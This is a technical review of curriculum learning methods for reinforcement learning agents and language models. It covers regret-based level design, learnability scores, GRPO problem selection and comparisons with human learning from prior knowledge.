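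| Task | Recent average | Slow average | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 98% | 97% | 0.01 |
| Being learned | 40% | 15% | 0.25 |
| Being forgotten | 50% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The algorithm samples tasks more often when the agent's performance on them is changing quickly. Because it ignores the sign of the change, it also returns to tasks the agent is getting worse at, which gives some protection against forgetting between stages. It can't distinguish a task the agent hasn't solved yet from an impossible one. With this method and an exploration bonus, the Minecraft agents consistently obtained diamonds, far beyond what the same reinforcement learning algorithm achieved alone.

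### Regret

Another family of methods uses regret, which is the best return any player could achieve on a level minus the return the agent achieves. If a perfect player would earn 0.9 in a maze and the agent earns 0.2, its regret is 0.7. Regret is zero on a maze the agent has mastered and also on a maze with no route to the goal, since a perfect player would earn nothing there either. Using regret therefore avoids a problem with simply generating the levels the agent does worst on, which tends to produce impossible ones.

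The difficulty is that nobody knows what a perfect player would earn on a newly generated level. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains the agent of interest (the protagonist), a rival (the antagonist) and a level builder (the adversary) together:

1. The adversary builds a level, for instance by placing the start, the goal and then the walls of a maze one by one.
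2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase regret, and the protagonist to reduce it.

An impossible maze earns the adversary nothing, because both agents fail. If the agents' reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve. For example, if the protagonist fails two mazes and the antagonist earns 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one, regret is higher for the short maze, so the adversary learns to build mazes like it. Once the protagonist can solve those, the adversary has to build harder ones.

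Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. All the methods did well on simple layouts, but on the two hardest mazes PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomisation never succeeded. Random placement of walls rarely produces anything like a maze, which probably explains much of the gap.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) generates levels at random instead of using a level builder, then chooses which ones to replay. It scores each level by the size of the errors that the agent's critic makes in predicting the return. If the agent solves a level half the time and the critic predicts 0.5, each attempt returns 1 or 0, so the prediction is always off by 0.5. On levels the agent always fails or has mastered, the critic learns to predict the return and the error vanishes.

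Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so PLR also favours levels it hasn't used for a while. It draws the next replayed level from

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

where $P_S$ favours high scores, $P_C$ favours levels in proportion to the time since the agent last played them, and $\rho$ sets the balance. In the best setting for Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, $\rho$ was 0.1, and a level's weight in $P_S$ was one over its rank raised to the tenth power. The top-ranked level was therefore about a thousand times as likely to come up as the second. With so much weight on one score, it is easy to see why stale scores would do damage. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that replay based on scores alone, or on staleness alone, did considerably worse than random selection.

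After training on 200 levels of each Procgen game, PLR agents scored 28% higher on unseen levels than agents trained with uniform sampling, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. A method based on the slope of recent returns, a form of learning progress, gained 3%. Altering the images the agent saw, a technique unrelated to task order, gained 30%, and combining it with PLR gained 76%. In a separate set of maze tasks, PLR with 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling from all of the roughly four billion. This is strong evidence that which levels an agent trains on can matter more than how many, though it comes from three training runs per method.

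ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds editing to replay. After the agent trains on a high-regret level, the program makes a small change to the level, such as moving an object (*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, 2025). It then runs the agent on the new version, estimates the regret and keeps the level if the estimate is high enough. A maze the agent can only just solve thus leads to others of about the same difficulty, which random generation might take a long time to produce.

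### Choosing from 25 billion tasks

The best-known success for automatic selection is AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA moves through simulated 3D worlds whose rules vary from task to task. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear when they come close together and leave a purple cube behind. Some rules can be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory between them.

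The game allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks, of which the team sampled 25 billion in advance. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so the team tried two ways of choosing among them. The simpler one was a filter that, before training on a task, compared the agent's scores with those of a policy that does nothing, and dropped the task unless the scores met certain conditions. The other was a form of PLR. Both strongly outperformed uniform sampling, and PLR did best, particularly when the agent had many trials. The advantage held when the team counted computation as well as training steps. Tasks became more complex during training under both methods, though neither was designed to select for complexity.

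The team trained each method only once for this comparison, which they justify by the small differences they saw between repeated runs. The filter's success also suggests that much of the benefit came from leaving out useless tasks, which is simpler than ordering the useful ones. Variety helped too, as agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion did better than agents with the same network size and a pool of 200 million.

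On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial about as fast as human players did. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, such as using one object as a tool to move another, and AdA solved some that people couldn't, probably because those tasks needed precise control. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, which is at least a century of play at normal speed.

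### What the regret scores measure

PLR and ACCEL were meant to find levels with high regret, but they rely on scores that only approximate it. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common scores. One averages the critic's positive errors, where the outcome was better than it predicted. The other compares the critic's predictions with the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. The researchers trained an agent to steer a simulated robot past obstacles, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and calculated both scores for each.

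The scores that existing regret-based methods use to choose training levels tended to rise with the agent's success rate. They were poor at identifying levels that the agent solved only sometimes, so the agent spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. When several robots had to navigate at once, none of the existing regret-based methods tested beat domain randomisation, which selects levels at random.

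The results supported the theory of regret more than the approximations used in its place. When the researchers gave a single-robot agent the true regret, calculated only on levels they knew to be solvable, it did as well as any method they tried. They suspect that the approximations fall short because of the critic, since a robot that sees only its surroundings can't predict well how an attempt will end. A simplified calculation supports this explanation. If a critic correctly predicted the agent's probability $p$ of solving a level, its error would be $1-p$ after a success and $-p$ after a failure. With negative errors counted as zero, the average error would be $p(1-p)$, which is zero for mastered and impossible levels and highest when $p$ is one half, so with a good critic the score would pick out the right levels.

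Rutherford and colleagues propose measuring $p$ directly instead of using the critic, and scoring each level by $p(1-p)$, which they call learnability. Here $p$ is the chance of a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it solves once in a hundred scores about 0.01. By default, their method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on an equal mixture of those and new random levels. It repeats the test after 50 updates.

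The score comes from Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They calculated how far one training step on a task moves a very simple agent, which makes a single choice between two actions, towards the best possible policy. The expected improvement is

$$2\,\eta\,p\left(1-\frac{p}{p^*}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p^*$ is the success rate of the best possible agent. If $p^*$ is 1, this is proportional to $p(1-p)$. But suppose that luck limits even a perfect agent to winning half the time. An agent that already wins half the time has nothing left to learn, and the formula gives zero, while $p(1-p)$ gives its maximum of 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues accordingly limit their method to tasks without chance events where the agent either succeeds or fails. The derivation also assumes that practice on one task has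 no effect on any other, and so leaves out transfer, the usual reason for having a curriculum at all.

Rutherford and colleagues found that selecting levels by learnability beat domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL with several robots. With a single robot, all the methods solved about the same share of levels on average, but learnability helped with the levels each agent found hardest. The pattern was similar in a standard maze game. In the maze game and with several robots, the researchers gave every method the same number of updates, without counting the extra test runs. With a single robot, they cut the number of updates to make up for the time those runs took. Other researchers have since used learnability to choose levels, including in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

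### Games the methods were not built for

Sullivan and colleagues tested whether these methods work outside the games they were developed in. After reproducing the earlier results, including PLR's gains on Procgen, they tuned every method separately for each of four games.

| Game | Result against random selection |
|---|---|
| Procgen | Only PLR did better |
| Crafter, a simplified Minecraft | Learning progress and learnability did far better, PLR somewhat better |
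| NetHack, a long and intricate dungeon game | No lasting benefit from any method |
| Neural MMO, an online world with 128 agents | No noticeable benefit from any method |

In NetHack, learning progress and learnability sped up the early part of training but led to lower final scores.

The gains in Crafter are easy to explain because its task list included 105 possible tasks and 1,024 impossible ones. Random selection therefore spent about nine episodes in ten on tasks that no agent could complete, and the resulting agent was barely better than one that acted at random. As with DeepMind's filter, a method could do well here largely by avoiding the impossible tasks.

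In NetHack, the automatic curriculum methods chose among the random seeds that generate the dungeons. Two games from the same seed can diverge within a few steps, so the seed is a poor predictor of how hard the game will be. The map may also have little effect on difficulty in Neural MMO, where 128 agents compete. A curriculum can't help much if what it varies has little effect on difficulty. In a further test on Neural MMO, Sullivan and colleagues designed a series of progressively harder reward functions by hand, and this curriculum beat the game's default reward on several measures.

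The comparison was somewhat unfair to two of the methods, learning progress and learnability. Both require a success rate, which Crafter provides but the other games do not. For the other games, the researchers had to convert the score into a number between failure and success, using a scale they chose by hand.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In the largest recent comparison, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) separated the effect of easy levels from the effect of choosing levels cleverly. They trained five simulated four-legged robots to walk over slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks. They ran each of 14 curricula five times on each robot, 350 runs in all, and gave every method the same number of training steps per robot.

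They included two random controls in addition to ordinary domain randomisation over the full range of terrain. One drew random levels and shrank them all to a tenth of full difficulty, and the other gave each random level a random difficulty. They also tested a standard terrain curriculum for legged robots. Each group of 32 simulated robots trains on one piece of terrain, which becomes a step harder when at least half the group succeeds and a step easier when the robots cover less than half the distance they should. Tong and colleagues' rule for shaping works in much the same way.

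The table shows the percentage of levels that two of the robots solved. The random levels were set at a quarter of full difficulty, and the new terrain consisted of structured courses, such as staircases and trenches, that no method had used in training.

| Method | Go1, random levels | Go1, new terrain | Barkour, random levels | Barkour, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
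| Random, all easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

Ordinary domain randomisation did badly, unlike in NetHack and the multi-robot navigation task. The full range of terrain was too hard. On three of the robots, even the best method solved at most 5% of full-difficulty levels, so an agent that trained only on those levels had few successes to learn from. Testing at a quarter of full difficulty favours methods that practised on easy terrain, but domain randomisation was not among the best on full-difficulty levels either, even though it had trained on them.

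On new terrain, training on random levels of mixed difficulty gave the Go1 robot about four-fifths of the terrain curriculum's gain over ordinary domain randomisation, and Barkour nearly three-fifths. On the other three robots, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on new terrain. Order therefore seems to have helped on two of the five robots and made almost no difference on the rest. The random mixture also had more variety, because it always drew new terrain while the curriculum kept the same 256 pieces throughout, so order may have helped a little more than the gap suggests.

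Gilewicz and colleagues rank the methods by how often each was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, across 20 combinations of robot and test. The terrain curriculum met this standard 13 times, ACCEL 11 times and ordinary domain randomisation never. The count is a rough guide, since a method with erratic results can qualify because its average is uncertain. On one robot, a variant of PAIRED that averaged 70% counted as among the best, while the easy random levels, at a steady 90%, did not. On Go1 and Barkour, the agents were still improving when training stopped, so some of the gains may be in learning speed rather than final skill.

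These results and those of Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the value of automatic selection depends on how many randomly drawn tasks can teach the agent something. When most are too hard to learn from, as in Crafter, DeepMind's worlds or steep terrain, nearly any method that avoids them gives a large gain. When random tasks are already mostly useful, or all about equally hard, choosing their order carefully adds little and can make results worse. PLR's result with 6,000 mazes is the clearest exception. Nobody has tested the pattern by varying the share of tasks that are too hard to learn from within a single game.

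### Tasks from language models

All of these methods choose from a space of tasks that a person has to define, though language models now do some of this work. One method in the Syllabus library uses a language model to filter for tasks that would still be interesting, given what the agent can already do. Researchers have since extended it to write new tasks in code. Sullivan and colleagues found that the filter did not work well when they combined it with learnability.

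In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained also adjusts its own training tasks. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, puzzles in which several characters must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. After each round of training, the model received a summary of its failures and adjusted the settings of the program that generates the puzzles. For each grid size, it could change the share of puzzles of that size, the density of holes and the share of puzzles in which a character has to wait for another, but it couldn't change the program's code. The model trained on puzzles with two characters and was tested on puzzles with three to five.

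| Characters in the test | One random configuration throughout | Model resets the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 18.7% |

The percentages are the share of valid solutions. The model's most successful choices resemble selecting tasks by learnability. It allotted 5% and then 3% of the puzzles to the largest grids, which it rarely solved, and shifted practice towards medium-sized ones.

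The comparison can't show that these choices were good, because the baseline kept a single random configuration for all three rounds and so also had less variety. A baseline with a new random configuration in each round would have tested whether the model chose better than chance. Chen and colleagues also tried six versions of the information they gave the model and picked the one that did best on the test puzzles, which biases the result in the model's favour. The result was also sensitive to the model's instructions. When they added details of the learning algorithm, the share of valid solutions fell below that of the fixed random configuration in all three tests.

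*TRACE* (2026) goes further and has a language model write the whole training environment. The model's instructions describe a skill that the trainee lacks, what the trainee does wrong and what correct behaviour looks like, with examples of its failures. The model must then write a program that generates scenarios from random seeds, lists the legal actions and rewards partial progress. A person no longer has to define the space of tasks, but a trainee that improves may have gained from the tasks themselves or from the partial rewards, and not from the order of the tasks.

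## Curricula in the reinforcement learning of language models

After pretraining a language model, developers often train it by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or code with tests. The reward is sparse because it usually comes only at the end of a long answer. But unlike an agent facing the combination lock for the first time, a pretrained model can already solve many of the problems, so it can start learning without a curriculum and has less need of one.

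### Why difficulty matters in GRPO

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. The update then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the other answers less likely. The weight of answer $i$ in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two right ones score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.46, so each right answer gets a weight of 1.62 and each wrong one −0.54. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every weight is zero. The model learns nothing from that group, although writing it took as much computation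 as any other.

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the share of groups of $G$ answers that contain both right and wrong ones is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Model's success rate on the problem | Informative groups, with eight answers each |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Easy problems therefore waste as much computation as hard ones. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured this waste on 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights. Before training, the model got 34% of the problems wrong in all eight attempts and 17% right in all eight. Generating more answers per problem reduced the waste only slowly. With uniform sampling, the share of uninformative groups fell from 62% at four answers per problem to 31% at 32.

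Larger groups do help with problems the model occasionally solves. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 128 answers is informative 72% of the time. *DRIVE* (2025) therefore uses more answers per problem in a second training stage on hard programming problems. If the success rate is zero, no group size is enough, and someone has to make the problem easier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) does this by adding hints or parts of the solution, much as the trainer of the combination lock sets the first choices for the agent.

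### Stages, filters and bandits

The simplest curriculum for GRPO has fixed stages. *Forge* (2026), which trains models on difficult optimisation puzzles, goes from easy to medium to hard, then repeats the cycle with new puzzles so that the model doesn't forget how to solve the easier ones. *AdaCuRL* (2025) adds harder problems only when the model's average accuracy shows it has mastered the current ones. Other methods stage the reward instead of the problems. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes one that first gives a program credit for each test it passes and later rewards only programs that pass them all, which is a form of shaping.

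Filters keep only problems on which the model's success rate falls within a set range. A developer can filter once before training, but the selection goes out of date as the model improves. DAPO keeps up with the model by filtering during training, discarding uninformative groups of answers and generating new ones until it has enough. However, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) estimates that such filtering requires two to three times as many answers per step.

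Bandit methods try to predict which problems will be informative before the model writes any answers. They are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler has to divide his money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he has hardly tried. Koyluoglu's version sorts the problems into nine bins, according to how many of eight attempts the model got right before training. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of how much the scores within a group vary, and a margin of uncertainty. This variation ranks problems in the same order as the learnability score used in games.

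The program picks each problem by Thompson sampling. It draws one random value for each bin from the range that the bin's estimate allows, then takes a problem from the bin with the highest value. It will therefore sometimes choose a bin estimated at 0.40 ± 0.05 over one at 0.45 ± 0.02. The program updates the estimates of the bins it used and widens the uncertainty of the others, so that it eventually tries them again.

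### Thompson sampling against uniform sampling

Koyluoglu compared this curriculum with uniform sampling in ten configurations that differed in the number of problems per training step and answers per problem. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method in each configuration took 168 runs. The two methods often needed different learning rates, so a shared rate could favour either one.

Before training, the model answered correctly 37.5% of the time. The best configuration with uniform sampling reached 41.6%, and the best with the curriculum 42.9%, so the curriculum increased the gain from training by about a third. Averaged over all ten configurations, however, the curriculum led by only 0.64 percentage points. It did worse than uniform sampling in three configurations, all with four problems per step.

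The curriculum stayed more than a point ahead in two configurations that Koyluoglu continued for four times as long, so it did more than speed up learning. But the model mainly became more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. It solved 15.1% of the test problems in all 16 attempts, against 14.2% with uniform sampling. The share it solved at least once was about the same, at 75.0% and 75.5%.

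Much of the benefit came from avoiding uninformative problems. In one configuration, removing the problems that the model always or never solved before training gave about half of the curriculum's gain, and fixed weights for the nine bins gave about two-thirds. DAPO matched the curriculum's accuracy but generated 2.1 times as many answers. But avoiding uninformative groups can't be the whole explanation, because across the ten configurations, the share of such groups that the curriculum removed was unrelated to how much it helped.

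Koyluoglu found larger savings on two other tasks. In programming, the curriculum matched uniform sampling's best accuracy with 63% as many answers and finished 1.3 points ahead. It reached a similar score with 45% as many answers when training a model to research financial questions and write reports. The second result is weaker because there was only one run per method and the curriculum's score stopped improving at that point. Almost every group was informative in that task, because the reports earned partial credit.

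These figures exclude the answers generated to sort the problems into bins. For the mathematics task, sorting took 303,760 answers, more than nine times as many as the largest run in the ten-configuration comparison. A laboratory that trains many models on the same problems could reuse the sorting, and Koyluoglu suggests ways to sort with less computation. For a team that trains one model once, the sorting would use far more answers than the curriculum saves.

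### The order of difficulty

Thompson sampling selects problems by how informative they are, so using it doesn't test whether easy problems should come first. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* by training a model with eight billion weights on programming problems in several orders, with three runs per order.

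- Uniform sampling did well mainly on easy problems, which dominated the training.
- Easy-to-hard training learned faster but tended to do worse on the harder test problems.
- Training that began with medium problems and moved to easier ones gave the most balanced results, though it gained little on the hardest problems.
- Training that began with the hardest problems was slower, and its results varied much more from run to run.

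The researchers suggest that starting with easy problems leaves a model less able to explore hard ones later, because its answers to a given problem become more alike during reinforcement learning. They also found that medium problems alone worked about as well as easy ones or better, and they caution that the benefit of starting with medium problems may come from the problems themselves rather than the order.

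In a separate experiment, a language model wrote easier versions of 1,012 hard problems, so that each easy problem led up to a particular hard one. A model trained on these chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems than one trained on unrelated problems of matching difficulty, but the differences on standard tests were marginal.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written solutions, allows a cleaner test of the effect of order because the model can learn from every example. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders. They ranked the problems by many measures of difficulty, including the number of reasoning steps, the model's own success rate and its confidence. No order was consistently best across models, tests and measures. The table shows three of their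 results for problems sorted by reasoning steps.

| Model and test | Shuffled | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school word problems (GSM8K) | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 4B, competition problems (MATH) | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B, competition problems (MATH) | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |

Each test had only 512 problems, so chance can easily move a score by two points, and some of the apparent winners are probably noise. With so many measures and tests, a few large gains are also likely by chance. The result is therefore stronger as evidence against a universal best order than as a guide to which order suits which model. However, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Complexity* that easy-first fine-tuning beat random order when they ranked problems by how many tokens a larger model needed to solve them.

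### How one level of difficulty affects another

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, propose a reason for these mixed results. When a model trains on hard problems, its performance on easy ones may improve or decline, depending on whether the two gradients point in similar directions. They define the relative transfer to level $i$ from training on level $j$ as

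$$Re(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients on the two levels and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) on easy problems and (1, 3) on hard ones. The transfer to the easy problems is 2/4, or 0.5, so a training step on hard problems reduces the loss on easy ones half as much as a step on the easy problems would. If the hard gradient were (−1, 3), the transfer would be −0.5, and practice on hard problems would undo some of the easy skill. That would be catastrophic interference between two levels of the same task.

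They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on three tasks, again with written solutions. One schedule went from easy to hard, another sampled examples at random, and a third replaced half of each easy-to-hard stage with random examples. In a fourth, the amount of revisiting at each level was based on the transfer estimates.

| Task | Easy to hard | Half random | Random | Based on transfer |
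|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic (iGSM) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles also kept improving performance on the easier ones, so the model could stop training on the easy puzzles. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, and the model needed to revisit earlier levels. This explains well why pure easy-to-hard training failed there, but not why the half-random schedule did best in arithmetic but not in programming. The theory would also be more convincing if it had predicted the best schedule for a new task.

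Gradients from GRPO can help or hinder one another in the same way. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that such interference is one reason their mixed schedules brought little benefit on standard tests.

### Running out of useful problems

A curriculum that only reorders a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of new ones. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that generate endless new problems at adjustable levels, for example by adding dice to a probability question. Its method replays levels where the model has mixed success and makes small changes to them, as ACCEL does with mazes. After 500 training steps on dice problems, the method's accuracy was far above the baseline.

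| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh levels chosen at random | 23.4% |
| Fixed set of levels, uniform sampling | 31.9% |
| Fixed set, two methods that favour useful levels | 31.2% and 33.3% |
| New levels generated near the model's limit | 71.8% |

Carefully choosing levels from the fixed set did little or no better than uniform sampling. Using new levels without selecting among them was no better, since random levels were mostly too easy or too hard. Combining new levels with careful selection gave a large gain in final ability, because the other methods stopped improving within about 200 steps. On the hard levels, the combined method reached 72.6% while the others stayed below 5.5%. On three tasks with 200 steps of training, the gains were smaller, about four to six points over the best alternative.

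The experiment didn't include a second model trained on the same generated problems in shuffled order, so it can't separate the effect of order from that of the material. It does suggest that curricula seem to help strong models less because a fixed set has fewer problems near their limit. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), a model with two billion weights solved 69 problems only some of the time, compared with 32 for a model with four billion and 28 for one with eight billion.

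Koyluoglu's results show a similar decline. In one configuration, the curriculum led by 1.6 points on a model with 1.7 billion weights and by 0.7 on one with four billion, although the larger model had only one run per method. The lead also depends on the training setup. These experiments trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and when Koyluoglu doubled the size of this set, the lead in the same configuration fell from 2.0 points to 0.5.

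Learning component skills first also seems to matter less for large models. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes models that call software tools to write weather reports. Some practised simpler tasks first, while others started with the reports. With four billion weights, tool calls failed 2.4% of the time after staged training and 21.5% without it. With 27 billion, the rates were 0.3% and 0.9%. The staged models also had extra training, so some of the difference at the smaller size may come from the added practice rather than the order of the tasks.

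### What the laboratories report

Laboratories use curricula on large models, but they have published few controlled tests at that scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion weights, of which it uses about 35 billion at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model first wrote 16 answers to each problem. If between 5% and 80% were right, it wrote the rest of a group of 128, and the group counted toward training only if its success rate was between 10% and 80%. A rejected problem therefore usually required 16 answers instead of 128. The set of accepted problems changes as the model improves, without anyone planning the order.

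*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, compares two training runs of a smaller experimental model. Both began with moderately difficult problems. One continued with similar problems and levelled off. The other switched to problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512, and it kept improving. The second run reached a higher final ability, but the gain may have come from the harder problems themselves. A run that mixed them in from the beginning would have shown whether the order mattered.

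The two laboratories got opposite results from raising the limit on answer length in stages. Microsoft AI first limited answers to about 8,000 tokens and doubled the limit in steps to 128,000, which considerably reduced the cost of early training. In the GLM-4.5 experiments, a similar progression caused a lasting drop in performance, and training at the full 64,000 tokens from the start worked better. The GLM model had already learned to write long answers in earlier supervised training, and the short limits made it lose that skill. Microsoft's model had no such skill to lose because it began reinforcement learning without having seen any worked reasoning.

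## Learning from others and from prior knowledge, in people and in agents

People's prior knowledge explains more of why they need so little practice than watching others does. The popular claim also includes the idea that people gain more than artificial agents do from watching others, and that this helps explain the difference in practice. Watching does help people, but the help they get on the spot saves them only minutes of play, while the agents of ten years ago needed hundreds of hours more play than people did.

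### People who watch before they play

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited online workers to play one of four Atari games they had never played. The workers knew only that the arrow keys and space bar controlled the game, and had at least 15 minutes to work out the rest. The researchers compared them with a deep Q-network, an agent that learns to predict how much reward will follow each possible action.

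People did better than random play within the first minute. In all four games, they needed a few minutes to pass the scores the network had reached after 46 and 115 hours. Within 15 minutes, they matched DeepMind's game tester, who had practised for two hours, in three of the games. In Frostbite and Venture, they also beat the score the network reached after 920 hours. The researchers had chosen these two games because people do better at them than the network ever does.

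These players had no help, so the researchers ran Frostbite, a game of ice floes, birds and fish, under three more conditions to see what help would add.

| Condition | Players | Average score in first game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, no help | 71 | 356 |
| Birds, fish and other creatures blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Watched another player for 86 seconds first | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the game's manual first | 72 | 1,848 |

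Watching a competent player tripled the first score, and reading the manual raised it about fivefold. The two groups' ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the manual may not be better than the video. Players without help took about five minutes to reach a score of around 1,000. Watching for less than a minute and a half therefore helped about as much as playing for five minutes. That is an efficient use of time, but five minutes is tiny compared with 920 hours. The experiment compared only first games, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasted.

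Tsividis and colleagues doubt that the watchers simply copied what they saw, because reading the manual also helped and the manual contains no moves to copy. They suggest that both groups used the information to build a mental model of how the game works. This is plausible, but the watchers could have copied even if the readers built such a model.

### What people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured the value of prior knowledge by redrawing a game so that players could no longer recognize familiar things. Players had to carry a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The rules and the shortest route were the same in every version, and 120 new players tried each one.

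The game was too large for the RL agents of the time, so the researchers had their agent play a smaller one. They gave it a bonus for reaching situations it could not yet predict, because another standard agent without such a bonus did not come close to finishing.

| Version of the game | People, average minutes | Agent, on the smaller game |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | about 4 million actions |
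| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | no reliable change |
| Background drawn to resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | no reliable change |
| Similar background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | nearly twice as many actions |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | no reliable change |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | not tested |
| Whole game turned on its side | about 3 | not tested |
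| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | not tested |

Most of the changes made no difference to the agent because it had no prior knowledge of how games work. Dubey and colleagues think the exception arose because the agent's network applies the same filters to every part of the image, which builds in an assumption that things that look alike behave alike. They tested the changes in gravity and controls only on people. An agent that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge of which way is down, so those changes would probably not have slowed it either.

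These results suggest that much of the speed gap comes from prior knowledge. In an early version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs and the agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Hiding every cue about objects made people 11 times slower in the large game. If it slowed them equally in the small one, the agent would still need about 120 times as many inputs as people. By this rough estimate, prior knowledge of objects would explain a large part of the gap, but much of it would remain unexplained.

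Prior knowledge must also explain some of what is left, because players of the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to play the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Not all of this knowledge comes from other people. A child probably learns that keys open doors by seeing someone do it. But the cues that mattered most were more general ones, that the world contains distinct objects and that similar things behave similarly. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants expect distinct objects by two months and sort things by similarity by three to five months, which is too early to owe much to teaching. Blurring the creatures in Frostbite probably made no difference because players could still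 see that there were objects and find out what each one did.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. The researchers built another game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How much practice Atari agents need now

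Agents have become far more efficient at learning games since 2017 without acquiring any human knowledge of them. Researchers usually measure this on Atari 100K, a set of 26 games in which an agent may take only 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human score.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, improved one of the best agents that don't plan ahead by training five copies side by side and averaging their predictions. The agent's average score over the middle half of all results rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but it used eight times as much computation. A single network about the same size as the five copies combined scored 0.72.

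EfficientZero V2 plans ahead, using a model of the game that it learns as it plays. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) calls it the strongest agent on this benchmark. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, its median score is 1.29 and its mean is 2.43, which a few very high scores pull up.

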